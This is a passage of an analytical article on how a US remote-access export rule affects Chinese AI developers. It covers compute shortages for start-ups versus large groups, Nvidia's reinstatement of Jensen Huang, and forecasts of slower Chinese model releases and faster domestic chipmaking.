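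Chinese chips can still help with training indirectly. If a company has 10,000 H200s in China and uses half of them to answer customers' questions, it can move that work to Huawei's chips and double the number of H200s available for training. SemiAnalysis suggests that labs will train in China and run their models abroad, which would also free chips in China for training. But Chinese companies had already been switching to domestic chips to run their models for at least a year, so they had already freed some of their Nvidia chips this way.

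### Large groups and start-ups

The shortage will probably hurt start-ups more than the big technology companies. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst who described the waits at SMIC, expects a fierce fight over computing power inside China. He told Kok and colleagues that companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, he said, because without overseas capacity they would have to rent from their rivals.

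Renting chips from a rival is risky when chips are scarce. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models and launched the latest, Qwen4-Max, in the week that BIS filed its rule. If it has 20,000 chips free for two months, it can train the next Qwen, sell computing time to a bank or rent the chips to Moonshot. Renting to Moonshot helps a competitor, but Alibaba can charge a high price. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, so it has a reason to keep all three in business.

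Large companies also have an advantage with the chips themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance can design their own, and a company that buys hundreds of thousands of processors can expect Huawei to send engineers to help rewrite its code. A start-up with a few hundred staff would have to take people off its next model to rewrite its code.

ByteDance has money and its own chips, but it also appears to have depended heavily on data centres in Malaysia, judging by DayOne's revenue. The large groups may therefore lose more computing power in absolute terms than the start-ups, but they are better placed because they have other resources left. A start-up whose whole overseas cluster is smaller than about 750 H100s may be able to keep it, though a cluster that size is little use to a company like Moonshot that trains very large models.

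### Huang's return

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on Monday 23 November, days after its chair said the company would not rehire him. President Trump had publicly pressed for his return and took credit for it, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump said the government had assured the board that it saw no national security threat and had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia's shares rose 33% when trading opened but remained well below their October peak.

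Some Chinese customers had cancelled orders or hesitated to place them after Huang left, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026). His return solved that problem, but most Chinese customers still needed permission and more supply, and Huang controlled only part of the supply. The US government's remote-access rule didn't change when he came back, and Nvidia didn't announce that it would resume H200 shipments.

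The Justice Department was still criminally investigating Megaspeed over possible export violations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was among the agencies investigating Nvidia over matters ranging from possible accounting irregularities to alleged chip smuggling. Three House committees were due to interview Huang in the week after his return. By 2 December lawmakers were complaining that he had denied sharing secrets and then become evasive, according to a headline carried by *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's copy of the Reuters budget story.

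Nvidia had meanwhile created two board committees, one on national security and export controls and another to investigate whether foreign intelligence services had targeted Huang. It had also begun looking for a new chief compliance officer. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would "double down on compliance" to avoid being accused again of being too close to China.

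Huang had been the most effective advocate of selling chips to China, but this was now much harder for him. Anything he said in favour of Chinese sales would remind Congress of the scandal, and he owed his job partly to a president who had told Nvidia to keep reviewing its export compliance. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought the main lesson for China was that it couldn't depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

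### Slower models and faster chipmaking

Analysts have forecast that the rule will leave Chinese models further behind and speed up Chinese chipmaking. Both forecasts could come true because they concern different periods.

The slowdown would come first. Ho expected new models to arrive much more slowly and the problem to get worse "in the coming months". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The slowdown won't show at once, because a model released in early 2027 may have been trained mostly on chips that the developer could still lawfully use at the time. Mid-2027, when Kimi K4 would arrive on Moonshot's more pessimistic schedule, is a better time to check.

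Longer gaps between releases would be enough to produce a lag of that size, even if each new model were as close to the American leader at release as before. If a developer's models are each two months behind at release and it releases one every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. Real lags should be smaller, because developers publish improved versions between major releases and several Chinese companies take turns in the lead.

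The forecast about chipmaking is much longer-term. Lau said all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips "over the longer run", and that the industry was progressing very fast. The budget shift somewhat supports his view, because it gives Chinese chipmakers the assured customers that Beijing apparently wanted them to have when it held back H200s.

Chinese chipmakers already had enough customers before the rule, but they were short of factories, memory and the most advanced manufacturing machines, which US controls keep out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect China to have its own versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei aims to make its chips seven times as powerful over two generations, partly by making them bigger and better at low-precision arithmetic. A sevenfold gain over the Ascend 950 would give it a chip about as fast as the B300, which Nvidia was already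 selling in 2026. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't have this until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same.

Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, but they wrote two months before the rule, so their forecast leaves out any extra investment the rule causes. More money could get new factories built sooner, which might make a difference in the 2030s. But it is unlikely to produce many more chips by mid-2027, when Moonshot and its rivals will need them.
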